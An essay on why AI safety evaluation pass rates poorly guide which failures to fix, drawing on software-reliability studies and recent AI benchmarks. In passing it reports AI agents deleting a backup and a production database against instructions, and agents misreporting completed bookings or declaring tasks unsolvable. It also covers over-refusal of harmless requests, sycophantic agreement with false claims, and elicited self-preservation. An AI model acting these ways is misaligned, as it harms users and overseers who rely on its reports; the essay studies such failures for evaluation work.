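# Pass rates in AI safety evaluations and the choice of which failures to fix

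## What a pass rate counts and what a repair decision needs

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves acceptably in situations where it could do harm. An evaluator gives the system a set of prompts or tasks and marks each output acceptable or unacceptable. The result is usually a pass rate, the share of judged outputs that meet the evaluation's criterion. This single number makes it easy to compare systems, but developers also run safety evaluations to find out what is wrong with a system and repair it. A pass rate of 96% means that 4% of the judged outputs failed. A developer with time to repair only some of those failures has to choose which ones, and it isn't clear how the pass rate could help with that choice.

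### From prompt to total

Evaluations in most areas of AI share the same basic structure, described in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023). A system faces a number of test instances, each instance gets a score (often just 1 or 0), and the evaluator condenses the scores into a few summary figures. The detailed choices make up the protocol. In NAAIMES's guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the protocol covers which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. NAAIMES is a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement. Its guide is mostly about capability tests, but a safety test needs the same decisions.

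In the simplest safety test, an item is a written prompt, such as a question about medication, and the output is a written answer. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, often over many steps, so its output also includes its actions. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt (the full record of messages and actions) from its outcome (the state of the test environment afterwards). An agent may say in the transcript that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

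A judge then decides whether the output is acceptable. The judge can be a person, a rule written in code, or another language model working from written criteria. Coded rules are fast and repeatable but tend to reject good answers in an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard for the other judges, but they are slow and expensive. Large evaluations therefore rely on model judges, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

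In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 0 or 1. They study red teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave, so a 1 means that the attack succeeded and the system failed. Many safety benchmarks publish an "attack success rate", which is the system's failure rate under attack. A failing case is one prompt or task together with an output that the judge marked unacceptable.

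### Three ways to score repeated outputs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that passes on one run can fail on the next. A prompt's failure probability is the chance that any one output to it fails, and a single output is a poor measurement of that chance. Evaluators therefore often collect several outputs per prompt, and then need to turn the verdicts into one score.

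Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), first reduces the repeated scores to one score per prompt and then computes the total over the prompts, according to AISI's documentation page *Scoring Metrics*. The rule for the first step matters a good deal if, for example, four of the system's five answers to a prompt pass and one fails.

- Under averaging, which is Inspect's default, the prompt scores 0.8.
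- Under a majority rule a prompt counts as passed when more than half of its outputs pass, so this one scores 1. (If no verdict holds more than half, Inspect leaves the prompt unscored.)
- Under at-least-one-failure scoring any failing output fails the whole prompt, so this one scores 0.

Evaluators of programming skill often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, because a programmer can keep whichever attempt works. At-least-one-failure scoring instead checks whether any attempt fails. *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark for security flaws in model-written cryptographic code, argues that security inverts the logic of pass@k, because a hardcoded key remains exploitable however clean the other samples are. *CIPHER* itself, however, reports an average, the share of outputs that contain a flaw. A stricter measure than pass@k is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts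 pass. If attempts are independent and each passes with probability q, pass^k equals q^k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that passes 75% of the time passes three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time, so its chance of at least one failure in three is about 58%.

An evaluator with a fixed batch of runs does not need to assume that the runs are independent. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, uses four attacked runs for each combination of task and agent software. It computes how likely a random draw of n of those four runs is to include at least one compromise. If k of the four runs were compromised, the answer is 1 − C(4−k, n)/C(4, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. One compromised run in four gives 25% for n = 1, 50% for n = 2 and 100% for n = 4. The benchmark's score is the average of these values over all combinations.

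The same outputs can therefore produce very different headline figures, so a reader needs to know the scoring rule to interpret them. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the one-attempt score and the at-least-one score as measuring different quantities. They calculate that if an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on a prompt, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Some benchmarks, such as *DUMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the security of agents, report both an average over attempts and an all-k-runs score. Each of these scores is a single number for the whole test.

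### An invented evaluation with 40 failures

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer tests an assistant on 1,000 prompts and collects one output for each. A judge passes 960 outputs and fails 40, for a pass rate of 96%.

| Prompts | How many | Failures | Failure rate | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 600 | 24 | 4% | The answer leaves out something minor |
| User states a false claim | 20 | 10 | 50% | The assistant agrees with the claim |
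| Assorted other requests | 379 | 5 | 1.3% | The output was fine and the judge got it wrong |
| Agent task on a file server | 1 | 1 | 100% | The agent deletes a backup without permission |

A failure is an unacceptable output, and a fault is a flaw in the system that causes one or more failures. Engineers have long made this distinction. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) lists faults, errors and failures as separate threats to a system. The ten agreements with false claims might come from a single fault, such as training that rewarded agreeable answers, or from several. The five judge errors are not evidence of a fault in the assistant.

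A failure group is a set of failing cases that share a describable feature or cause (the research literature often calls it a "slice" or a "cluster"). The prompts show that the 24 omissions share a subject, but we can't tell from the table whether they also share a cause.

### Why the total cannot name the failures

Someone given only "96% of 1,000" could recover just two column totals from the table, 1,000 prompts and 40 failures. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷¹ ways to choose which 40 prompts fail, and all of them give the same pass rate. Two assistants with this pass rate could therefore be very different for users. One might have all 40 failures as omissions in medical advice, while the other might agree with all 20 false claims but leave the backup intact.

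The evaluation software records a verdict for every prompt, so anyone with the log can find the 40 failing cases without guessing among 10⁷² possibilities. The counting argument applies fully only to people who see just the total. But the log does not rank the failures by importance, and the obvious ways of ranking them disagree. The medical omissions rank first by count, with 60% of all failures. The agent task ranks first by failure rate, but one attempt at one task is too little to give a meaningful rate. The false claims are next, at 50% of 20 prompts. The agent task probably also ranks first by likely harm, because the agent deleted a backup. Repairing all 24 omissions would raise the pass rate to 98.4%, while repairing the deletion would raise it to 96.1%.

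Real logs can be lopsided in similar ways. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents that call tools on live servers. Across 54,000 runs, 49% of classified failures were incomplete aggregation, meaning that the agent did not finish gathering and combining the values the task required. A destructive tool was within reach in 8,496 runs, and agents used it in 75 of them (0.9%). The paper describes this rate as reassuring, and perhaps it is, but a developer who sorted the log by frequency would reach incomplete aggregation long before the 75 runs in which an agent took a forbidden, destructive action.

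In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, individual safety criteria pass 94.0% of the time, close to the invented 96%. Ten of its 362 safety criteria account for 39.0% of the safety failures. The most-failed safety criterion in the benchmark's release subset requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered, and 79.5% of submissions failed it, including any that never mentioned the pickup. *ShellBench* finds the same pattern in six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that subset, so these criteria partly measure whether the answer is complete. In a freight task, a smaller share of submissions (40.3%) recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which is arguably a more serious failure than failing the pickup criterion.

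### What a repair decision needs

A repair is any change meant to stop a failure from recurring, such as more training, new instructions, a filter, or a narrower set of permissions. To choose one, a developer needs the failing cases themselves, including transcripts, because different behaviours can produce the same "fail". AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a study of 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Several others gave up on hard tasks, declaring them unsolvable in around 30% of their messages. A pass rate doesn't distinguish refusing or giving up from an honest attempt that fell short, and no single change would address all three.

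It also helps to know what the failing cases have in common. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. That breakdown shows a developer where to start, which the overall accuracy doesn't. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging AI advice in industrial plants, similarly notes that two systems can have the same total score when one copes badly with degraded evidence and the other only picks less useful but still permissible actions.

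A repair decision also depends on severity, which is how much harm a failure would do in use. A plain pass rate gives every failure the same weight. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that a success rate cannot distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. They cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. They score how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how serious the breaches are. The invented backup deletion is one case in 40, and the 96% pass rate does not single it out.

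Exposure is how often the situation that triggers a failure arises in real use, and test results are a poor guide to it. The developer in the example wrote 600 medical prompts and 20 with false claims, perhaps because medical prompts were easier to collect. If the developer had written 200 false-claim prompts and the same 50% had failed, the pass rate would have been about 89% for the same assistant. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stress that a count of failures becomes a rate only when divided by exposure, which for AI systems might be miles driven, hours of tasks or number of tool calls. In their example from self-driving car test records in California, ranking manufacturers by the total number of times their cars dropped out of autonomous mode gives a different order from ranking them by the number per mile.

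Finally, a repair decision depends on how much work the repair takes and what else it might damage. Pan and colleagues count both retraining a model and tightening a permission as repairs, but the two take very different amounts of work. Side effects can be harder to estimate. Anthropic warns of teams that fix one failure and create others, and describes its own trouble teaching its assistant when to search the web. Testing only the cases where the assistant should search can produce one that searches for almost everything, so the team also had to test cases where it should not, and it took many rounds to find a balance. In the invented example, blocking deletions without confirmation might take an afternoon. Getting the assistant to challenge false claims might take a new round of training and leave it more argumentative with users who are right.

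Developers rarely have all of this when they choose what to repair first. One view is that they should make whichever changes raise the pass rate most, probably beginning with the 24 medical omissions. Another is that they should look for groups of related failures, such as the ten agreements with false claims, because repairing a shared fault could remove many failures at once, including some that the test never triggered. A third is that they should repair the most serious failures first, however rare they are in the log, beginning with the deleted backup.

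## The view that the pass rate should guide repair

The simplest way to choose a repair is to estimate how much each candidate would raise the pass rate and start with the largest gain. If the test prompts resemble what users actually type, the share that fail is an estimate of how often users will encounter a failure. If all failures are also equally harmful and all repairs take the same effort, the repair that raises the pass rate most also spares users the most harm.

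Rates also have practical advantages. A developer can run the same test on last month's version and this month's and compare the results, which is hard to do with a collection of transcripts. Rates also help developers avoid giving too much weight to anecdotes. After seeing one vivid transcript, a team can spend weeks on a failure that affects one user in a million, while a duller failure reaches thousands of people a day. Software engineers made this argument decades ago and had data to support it.

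### Frequent and rare failures in IBM's software

In a 1984 study of IBM software, Ed Adams asked whether customers should install fixes before the defects had caused them any trouble. Fixes cost money to prepare and install, and they can contain design errors of their own. Adams modelled each defect as causing problems at random, at its own rate, while the software runs, so the benefit of removing a defect depends on how many problems it would otherwise have caused. He found that most of the benefit came from removing a relatively small number of high-rate defects, which turn up early in the software's service life. For most defects that surface after hundreds of months of use, a typical customer would do better to wait for trouble and fix it then.

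*Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints Adams's data for nine major IBM products. The products included an operating system and a database system, yet the proportions of rare and frequent failures were nearly the same in all nine. The averages are as follows.

| Average time between failures for one user | Share of fixes | Share of the failures a typical user meets |
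|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is each class's share of fixes divided by the years between failures, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The two rarest classes accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but 2.9% of the failures that a typical user would meet. The two most frequent classes accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures.

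Cobb and Mills use these figures to argue against coverage testing, in which testers try to exercise every path through a program. They prefer tests drawn at random from expected use, which they calculate are 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures. They were promoting their own development method, which included this kind of testing, so I treat that estimate with some caution, but the skew in the table doesn't depend on it.

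They also report that Adams traced each failure to its origin and found that, in most cases, somebody had introduced the cause while trying to fix another failure. This is a reason to make few repairs, reserve them for frequent failures, and measure the whole system again after each repair.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, show why frequent failures tend to disappear first. Suppose a fault causes failures at an average rate λ, and engineers remove it as soon as it causes one. The chance that it survives for a time t is e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is λe^(−λt). This is small if the fault is very frequent, because engineers have almost certainly removed it, or very rare, because it rarely causes failures. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718.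 After 1,000 hours of use, no single fault can be expected to contribute more than one failure per 2,718 hours. For N faults the bound is N/(et).

The result assumes that somebody notices every failure and that the repair works. If a fault has to cause d failures before engineers remove it, the bound is d times higher. For language models, d may be large, because users are unlikely to complain when the assistant confirms their false beliefs, and another round of training may make the behaviour rarer without ending it.

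### Testing to measure and testing to find

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, describe how to guide a project by its failure intensity, the number of failures expected per unit of running time. The method requires an operational profile, a list of the inputs the software will receive and how often each occurs. Testers draw test cases in those proportions, record the running time between failures, and repair what they find. They continue until the failure intensity falls below an agreed objective, at a chosen level of confidence.

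In their worked example, testers have seen 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time. The best estimate of the current intensity is 0.85 failures per hour, and the objective is 0.05. The fitted model predicts that the team will reach the objective after about five more hours of testing and five more failures to repair. With 95% confidence, it will take no more than 10.2 more hours and 14 more failures. A manager can see from this that the software isn't ready for release and roughly how much work remains.

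The operational profile matters because most testers don't sample from it. They look for inputs that they expect to break the program. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call this debug testing and compare it with operational testing, which samples from expected use. They judge each method by how often the software would still fail in use after the team has repaired everything that method's tests exposed.

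They avoid counting faults, because two programmers can fix the same failure in different ways and disagree about what was wrong. They count failure regions instead. A failure region is the set of inputs that a particular fix would stop from failing. Let qᵢ be the chance that one real use falls in region i, and dᵢ the chance that one debug test does. After T tests, the expected chance that a real use fails is

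- Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T for debug testing, and
- Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T for operational testing.

The term (1 − dᵢ)^T is the chance that all T debug tests miss region i. If they do, the region stays in the program and keeps adding qᵢ to the failure rate. If any test hits it, the region is repaired perfectly under the model's assumptions and adds nothing. The same formula applies to operational testing, with dᵢ = qᵢ, because its tests are drawn in the same proportions as the inputs in real use.

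An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a program has one large failure region, hit by 1% of real uses, and 50 tiny ones, each hit by one use in 100,000. The testers' instincts favour the tiny regions, so each debug test has a 1% chance of hitting any given tiny region and a 0.01% chance of hitting the large one. After 200 debug tests, the team has repaired about 43 regions, and the expected failure rate in use has fallen from 1.05% to 0.99%. After 200 operational tests, it has repaired about one region, and the expected failure rate is 0.18%. Frankl and colleagues call this kind of case the "debugger's nightmare", because the debugging seems to succeed but barely reduces the failure rate.

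If debug tests are more likely than operational tests to hit every failure region (dᵢ > qᵢ for all i), debug testing leaves fewer failures than the same number of operational tests. The better method can also change as testing goes on. In one of the paper's examples, one region causes a failure in one use in 1,000, and 19 smaller regions each cause a failure in one use in 10,000. The debug testers are good at finding the largest region but rarely find the others. After 400 tests, debug testing is slightly ahead, with an expected failure rate of 0.00226 against 0.00250. After 10,000 tests, operational testing has reduced the rate to 0.0007, while debug testing has reduced it only to 0.0019.

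Red teaming is debug testing in this sense, and so are most safety benchmarks, because their authors write prompts to provoke failures. Frankl and colleagues point out that if testers choose inputs without sampling from use, the chance of a failure in testing need not be related to the chance of one in use. I think this is the most serious problem for a developer who wants to use a safety benchmark's pass rate to decide what to fix. Adams's data support fixing the failures that users meet most often, but a high failure rate on prompts written to provoke failures may reflect a failure that users hardly ever meet.

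### Rates in current AI evaluations

Some recent work does try to sample from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the openings of anonymised conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is then a forecast of the share after release. The researchers tested this method on four deployments in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, making their predictions before seeing the outcomes for GPT-5.4 and retrospectively for the other three. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the new rate much better than the baselines did. The models also showed signs of taking the conversation for a test about as often in the simulations as in real use, whereas ordinary evaluations are easier to recognise as tests.

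This is close to an operational profile for a chat assistant, and it makes the case for using pass rates to guide repair much stronger than ordinary benchmarks would. But the method regenerates only one reply, so it doesn't show how the rest of the conversation would have changed with the new model. Past conversations also can't include uses that people only attempt once a more capable model is available.

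Other evaluations measure rates in invented scenarios. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool released through Anthropic, starts from a researcher's description of one behaviour. A language model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, and plays the user and any software tools while the tested model responds. A judge model scores each run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The elicitation rate is the share of runs that score at least 7. The published results cover 16 models and four behaviours, including self-preservation and going along with a user's delusions, with three suites of 100 runs for each pairing of model and behaviour.

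Bloom seems to measure something real. On 40 transcripts, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores. The team also instructed models to show ten odd traits, and Bloom separated the altered models from the originals for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model showed about as often. But the rate also depends on which model plays the user. On one trait, the average scores of an altered model and its original differed by about six points when other models played the user, but by only about one point when GPT-5 did. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the true frequency of these behaviours is generally unknown, and they advise users to cite every Bloom figure with the configuration that produced it.

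An elicitation rate is therefore better suited to comparisons than to forecasts. In one experiment, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it chose between several options, one of which was tied to itself, and its bias towards that option fell. The transcripts showed that it was increasingly noticing the conflict of interest and declining to judge its own option, rather than spreading its choices more evenly. The rate showed that the behaviour had changed, but the researchers needed the transcripts to see how. Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend using Petri, an exploratory tool, to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is.

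The pass rate is harder to use as a guide to repair when it averages several behaviours. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies a statistical method from human testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. The method gives each model an ability θ and each test item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates more able models from less able ones. The chance of a pass is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), so a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time.

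The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and asked how many underlying dimensions could explain the differences between models. For the 134 models with complete scores, one dimension explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. They called these three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77.

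Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests and one tests over-refusal. A developer could therefore raise the plain average by making a model refuse more of everything, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn. The assistant would then be less useful to people with ordinary questions.

Even on a single benchmark, two AI systems with the same score may need different repairs. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HarmBench results for 81 AI models and asked whether a single refusal ability could explain which prompts each one passed. The best statistical model with one ability had an error of 0.322 in predicting held-back results, compared with 0.258 for a model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. Three other sets of harmful prompts in the same collection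 had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, which left little room to see an improvement.

The same methods do help with frequent measurement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items could estimate a model's score on several of the benchmarks, which cuts the cost by 97–99%. A developer could run a test that short on every intermediate version of a model. But the method tends to select items that a model has about an even chance of passing, and before fitting it the researchers removed every item on which all the models got the same result. That excludes any item that every model fails, which would not help rank the models but could reveal a failure that all of their developers urgently need to fix.

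### Ranking the invented repairs by gain

In the invented evaluation, a developer who ranked repairs by gain in pass rate would fix the medical omissions first, which would raise the rate to 98.4%. The agreements with false claims would come second (97.0%) and the deleted backup last (96.1%). Correcting the judge's five mistakes would raise the rate to 96.5%, more than preventing the deletion would, without changing the assistant.

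This order depends on the developer's mix of prompts, just as the pass rate does. The model fails on 4% of medical prompts and 50% of false-claim prompts, so the medical repair removes more failures than the false-claim repair only if medical prompts outnumber false-claim prompts by more than 12.5 to 1. The ratio in the test is 30 to 1, but the order reverses if users ask ten medical questions for every false claim they state.

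A developer with usage figures can correct for this by weighting each group's failure rate by how often its situation arises. That would probably settle the order of the first two repairs. It wouldn't help much with the deletion, because one failure in one attempt is compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 100%. The ranking also ignores severity. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge making the same simplification. They measure a bug's importance only by how often it causes failures, but add that their results could apply separately to failures of each level of severity.

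### Whether to act and whether the repair worked

A defender of pass rates could reply that this exercise sets too high a standard. A doctor uses a thermometer to decide whether to investigate and whether the treatment is working, even though it doesn't identify the infection. Musa and Ackerman take roughly this position. They say reliability measurement mostly serves to establish whether software is good enough to pass on, and that finding the inputs on which the software fails is outside the scope of such measurement. On this account, the developer uses the pass rate to decide whether to act and whether a repair worked, and the log to choose the repair.

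I find this reply convincing about what pass rates are good for, but accepting it means giving up the original claim that the pass rate should determine which failures to fix. The two remaining uses of pass rates also depend on certain conditions.

A pass rate can support a decision to act if the developer has set a threshold in advance and the prompts are realistic. Even then, a serious failure can go unfixed if there is only one threshold. With a release threshold of 95%, the invented assistant would be released with the deletion in its log unfixed. Separate thresholds for different classes of severity would help, and Musa and Ackerman allow for them, but checking a very low acceptable rate takes a great deal of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 conversations, a developer needs about 300,000 sampled conversations without that failure.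 Frankl and colleagues consider such a demonstration infeasible for software that must be extremely reliable. Operational testing is also unlikely to find such a failure so that it can be repaired, so they see debug testing as the only hope of improving the software further.

Whether a rate can show that a repair worked depends largely on the size of the repair. If the developer tested the unrepaired assistant on a fresh set of 1,000 prompts with the same mix, chance alone would typically make the number of failures differ from 40 by about six. A drop of 24 would stand out clearly, but a drop of ten could easily be luck, and a drop of one would be undetectable. Bloom's suites of 100 runs are noisier. A measured rate of 4% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so one suite before a repair and one after could not reliably show that the rate had halved.

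Testing the repaired behaviour separately avoids much of this problem. If the assistant failed ten of 20 false-claim prompts before the repair and none of 20 new ones after it, that would be strong evidence that the repair worked on prompts of that kind. The full test also checks for damage elsewhere, which Adams's findings suggest is a real danger. Suppose the repair also makes the assistant argue with users who are right, causing 30 new failures among the other prompts. The assistant would still pass every prompt in the separate test, but its overall pass rate would fall from 96% to 94%.

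## The view that groups of related failures should guide repair

Yang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *BoardSafety*, asked six small language models whether operations were safe for specific development boards, which are bare circuit boards used to build prototypes. A 9-volt supply suits one Arduino board but exceeds another's limit, so the correct verdict depends on the manufacturer's documentation. Some of the 298 scenarios omit the number needed to decide, so the correct verdict is "insufficient information". The table shows the results when the models were given the board's rules in the prompt and had to reason in four set steps.

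| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Lowest pass rate of the six models | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation breaks a limit | 113 | 66.4% | 84.1% |
| Operation is well within the limits | 58 | 20.7% | 91.4% |
| Decisive fact is missing | 41 | 0% | 19.5% |
| Same setup on a different board | 32 | 43.8% | 81.3% |
| Value is just inside or outside a limit | 30 | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| Manufacturer explicitly allows the operation | 24 | 16.7% | 79.2% |
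| All | 298 | 46.3% | 69.1% |

There were 27 scenarios that all six models got wrong. Of these, 26 were among the 41 scenarios that left out the decisive fact, and only one was among the other 257. The models gave the verdict "insufficient information" in at most 4% of scenarios, although it was correct in 13.8%. A single tendency, to give a definite verdict even when the decisive fact is missing, would account for nearly all of the shared failures.

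### Why a group might be a better target than a rate

If failures cluster like this, a developer can fix many of them by working on a few groups. The best of the six models, Gemma-3-12B, failed 92 scenarios, and 33 of those failures were in the 41 scenarios with a missing fact. Training it to detect missing facts could raise its pass rate from 69% to as much as 80%.

The larger hope is that the failures in a group share a cause, so that one repair also removes failures the test never triggered. A group is in effect a guess, made before the repair, at what Frankl and colleagues call a failure region, the set of inputs that a single fix would correct. If the guess is right, a model that learns to ask for a missing voltage should also ask for a missing current or temperature on boards the benchmark doesn't cover.

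A group of related failures also gives people a specific problem to work on. An engineer told to "raise the pass rate by two points" still has to decide what to change, while "the model gives verdicts when the voltage is missing" is nearly a bug report. A manager can assign that problem to someone, who can then write new scenarios of the same kind to test whether the repair worked.

*BoardSafety* also shows that overall accuracy can rise substantially while one group of failures barely changes. Adding the manufacturer's rules to the prompt raised the models' average accuracy by more than ten percentage points. A developer who ranked repairs by gain would be right to make that change early. But even with the rules, the models in the table failed at least four in five of the scenarios with a missing fact.

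The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that related failures share a cause. Yang and colleagues leave repairs to future work, so nobody knows yet whether one change would fix the 26 shared failures. A high pass rate on one group can also be misleading. Llama-3.2-3B has the highest pass rate on operations that break a limit (84.1%), but it passes only 25.9% of the operations that are well within the limits. Much of its apparent success probably comes from calling most operations unsafe.

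### A formal definition

*BoardSafety* sorted its scenarios into types before testing any model. Most evaluation logs have no such labels, or have labels for the wrong things, so someone has to find the groups afterwards. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) formally defined this task and called it the slice discovery problem.

A slice is a set of cases that share an attribute, and it includes passes as well as failures. Let S equal 1 for a case inside the slice and 0 for a case outside it. Let ℓ be the score of one output, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The system underperforms on the slice if

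E[ℓ | S = 1] < E[ℓ | S = 0] − ε

The left side is the pass rate inside the slice, and the right side is the pass rate outside it minus a margin ε, which the evaluator chooses. Eyuboglu and colleagues used a margin of ten percentage points in their experiments. The slice must also be coherent, which means it must match a concept that a specialist in the field would recognise. Without this requirement, finding an underperforming slice would be trivial, because the set of all failures would qualify with a pass rate of zero. A failure group, in the strict sense, is the set of failing cases inside a coherent slice on which the system underperforms.

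A discovery method receives the system and a set of labelled cases, and returns rules that assign cases to groups. It succeeds if, for every true slice, at least one returned group consists mostly of members of that slice, meaning that their share of the group exceeds a threshold β. The group does not have to contain the whole slice, so a method can succeed by finding ten typical members of a slice of 500. Success by this standard is therefore little evidence of how far a failure extends.

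Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, use a stricter notion of coherence, in which the errors in a slice must be "wrong for the same reason". A set of X-rays from one hospital is coherent in Eyuboglu and colleagues' sense because a radiologist would recognise the category, but it meets the stricter definition only if the model misreads them all for the same reason, such as a mark left by that hospital's scanner.

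By this definition, the medical prompts in the invented evaluation aren't an underperforming slice, even though they contain 60% of the failures. They fail 4% of the time (24 of 600), and so do the other prompts (16 of 400). Most of the logged failures are medical because the developer wrote so many medical prompts. The false-claim prompts fail 50% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the other prompts (30 of 980), so they easily qualify under a ten-point margin.

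The 24 medical failures are related by their answers, which all leave something out, rather than by their prompts. The methods below differ mainly in whether they group failures by what the prompts have in common or by what went wrong in the outputs.

### Grouping the false-claim failures by hand

In the invented log, the developer could find the false-claim group without any software. The first step is to read the 40 failing cases and write a short note on each. Suppose three of the notes describe these exchanges:

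- A user says that the Great Fire of London was in 1766 and asks who was king, and the assistant names George III.
- A user says that Python lists start at position 1 and asks for a loop, and the assistant writes one that skips the first item.
- A user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks about the parliament there, and the assistant describes it.

Sorting by subject would put these failures under history, programming and geography. Judging by the notes, a better description is that the user states something false and the assistant goes along with it.

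The developer then applies the first half of that description to all 1,000 prompts, including those that passed, and finds that 20 contain a false claim. Ten of those 20 failed, which suggests that the assistant is unreliable whenever a user is mistaken. If 600 prompts had contained a false claim, ten failures would suggest an occasional lapse.

Next, the developer asks whether chance could explain the result. If false-claim prompts failed at the overall rate of 4%, 20 of them would produce 0.8 failures on average. The chance of ten or more is

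Σ C(20, k) × 0.04ᵏ × 0.96²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to k = 20

which comes to about 1.3 in a billion. The same calculation would find nothing odd about the medical prompts, because 24 failures is exactly what a 4% rate predicts for 600 prompts.

This calculation is a little too generous, because the developer chose the description after reading the failures. Someone who tries enough descriptions will eventually find one that fits failures grouped together by chance. Ten failures in 20 prompts is still strong evidence, because even with a million candidate groups of that size, the chance that any of them would reach ten failures by luck is at most about 0.13%. Three failures in 20 would be much weaker evidence. The chance of three or more is 4.4%, so a developer who checked 50 such groups would expect about two of them to have that many by luck.

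The group may also be too broad. Suppose that the user mentions a relevant job ("as a history teacher, I know that...") in 12 of the 20 prompts, and that the assistant fails on nine of those 12 but only one of the other eight. If the ten failures had fallen at random among the 20 prompts, nine or more would land in the 12 that mention a job about 1% of the time. The fault might then be deference to claimed expertise, and the developer would want to repair that instead of making the assistant more argumentative with everyone. Twenty prompts are too few to be confident, but the developer can use the pattern to decide which prompts to write next.

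Reading 40 failures takes an afternoon, but most teams cannot read 40,000, so researchers have spent several years automating parts of the work.

### Grouping inputs that resemble each other

*Domino* is a method for classifiers, models that choose a label from a fixed list. Its motivating example is a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays partly from the presence of chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. The model tends to miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't yet have a drain, the patients who most need a diagnosis. Hospital records often omit whether an X-ray shows a drain, so this group can't be found by filtering those records.

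The method needs a set of labelled inputs, the classifier's predictions for them, and an embedding model. This model turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs have similar lists. *Domino* uses embedding models that place images and phrases in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". The method then has three steps.

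1. It computes an embedding for every input.
2. It fits a mixture model, which assumes that each input came from one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which group each input belongs to and updating the description of each group.
3. It averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and looks for the phrase that best matches what is left.

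Because the mixture model includes both true and predicted labels, it tends to group errors of the same type, such as false alarms. The setting γ controls how much the labels count. At zero, the groups depend only on what the inputs look like. At high values, they depend mostly on the type of error, so a group can contain inputs with little else in common.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested *Domino* in 1,235 settings, each built around a known weak slice so that they could check its answers. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings the slice was rare in the training data, in others a misleading feature was correlated with the label, and in the rest the training labels were unreliable. *Domino* found the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the slice's correct name first among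 thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

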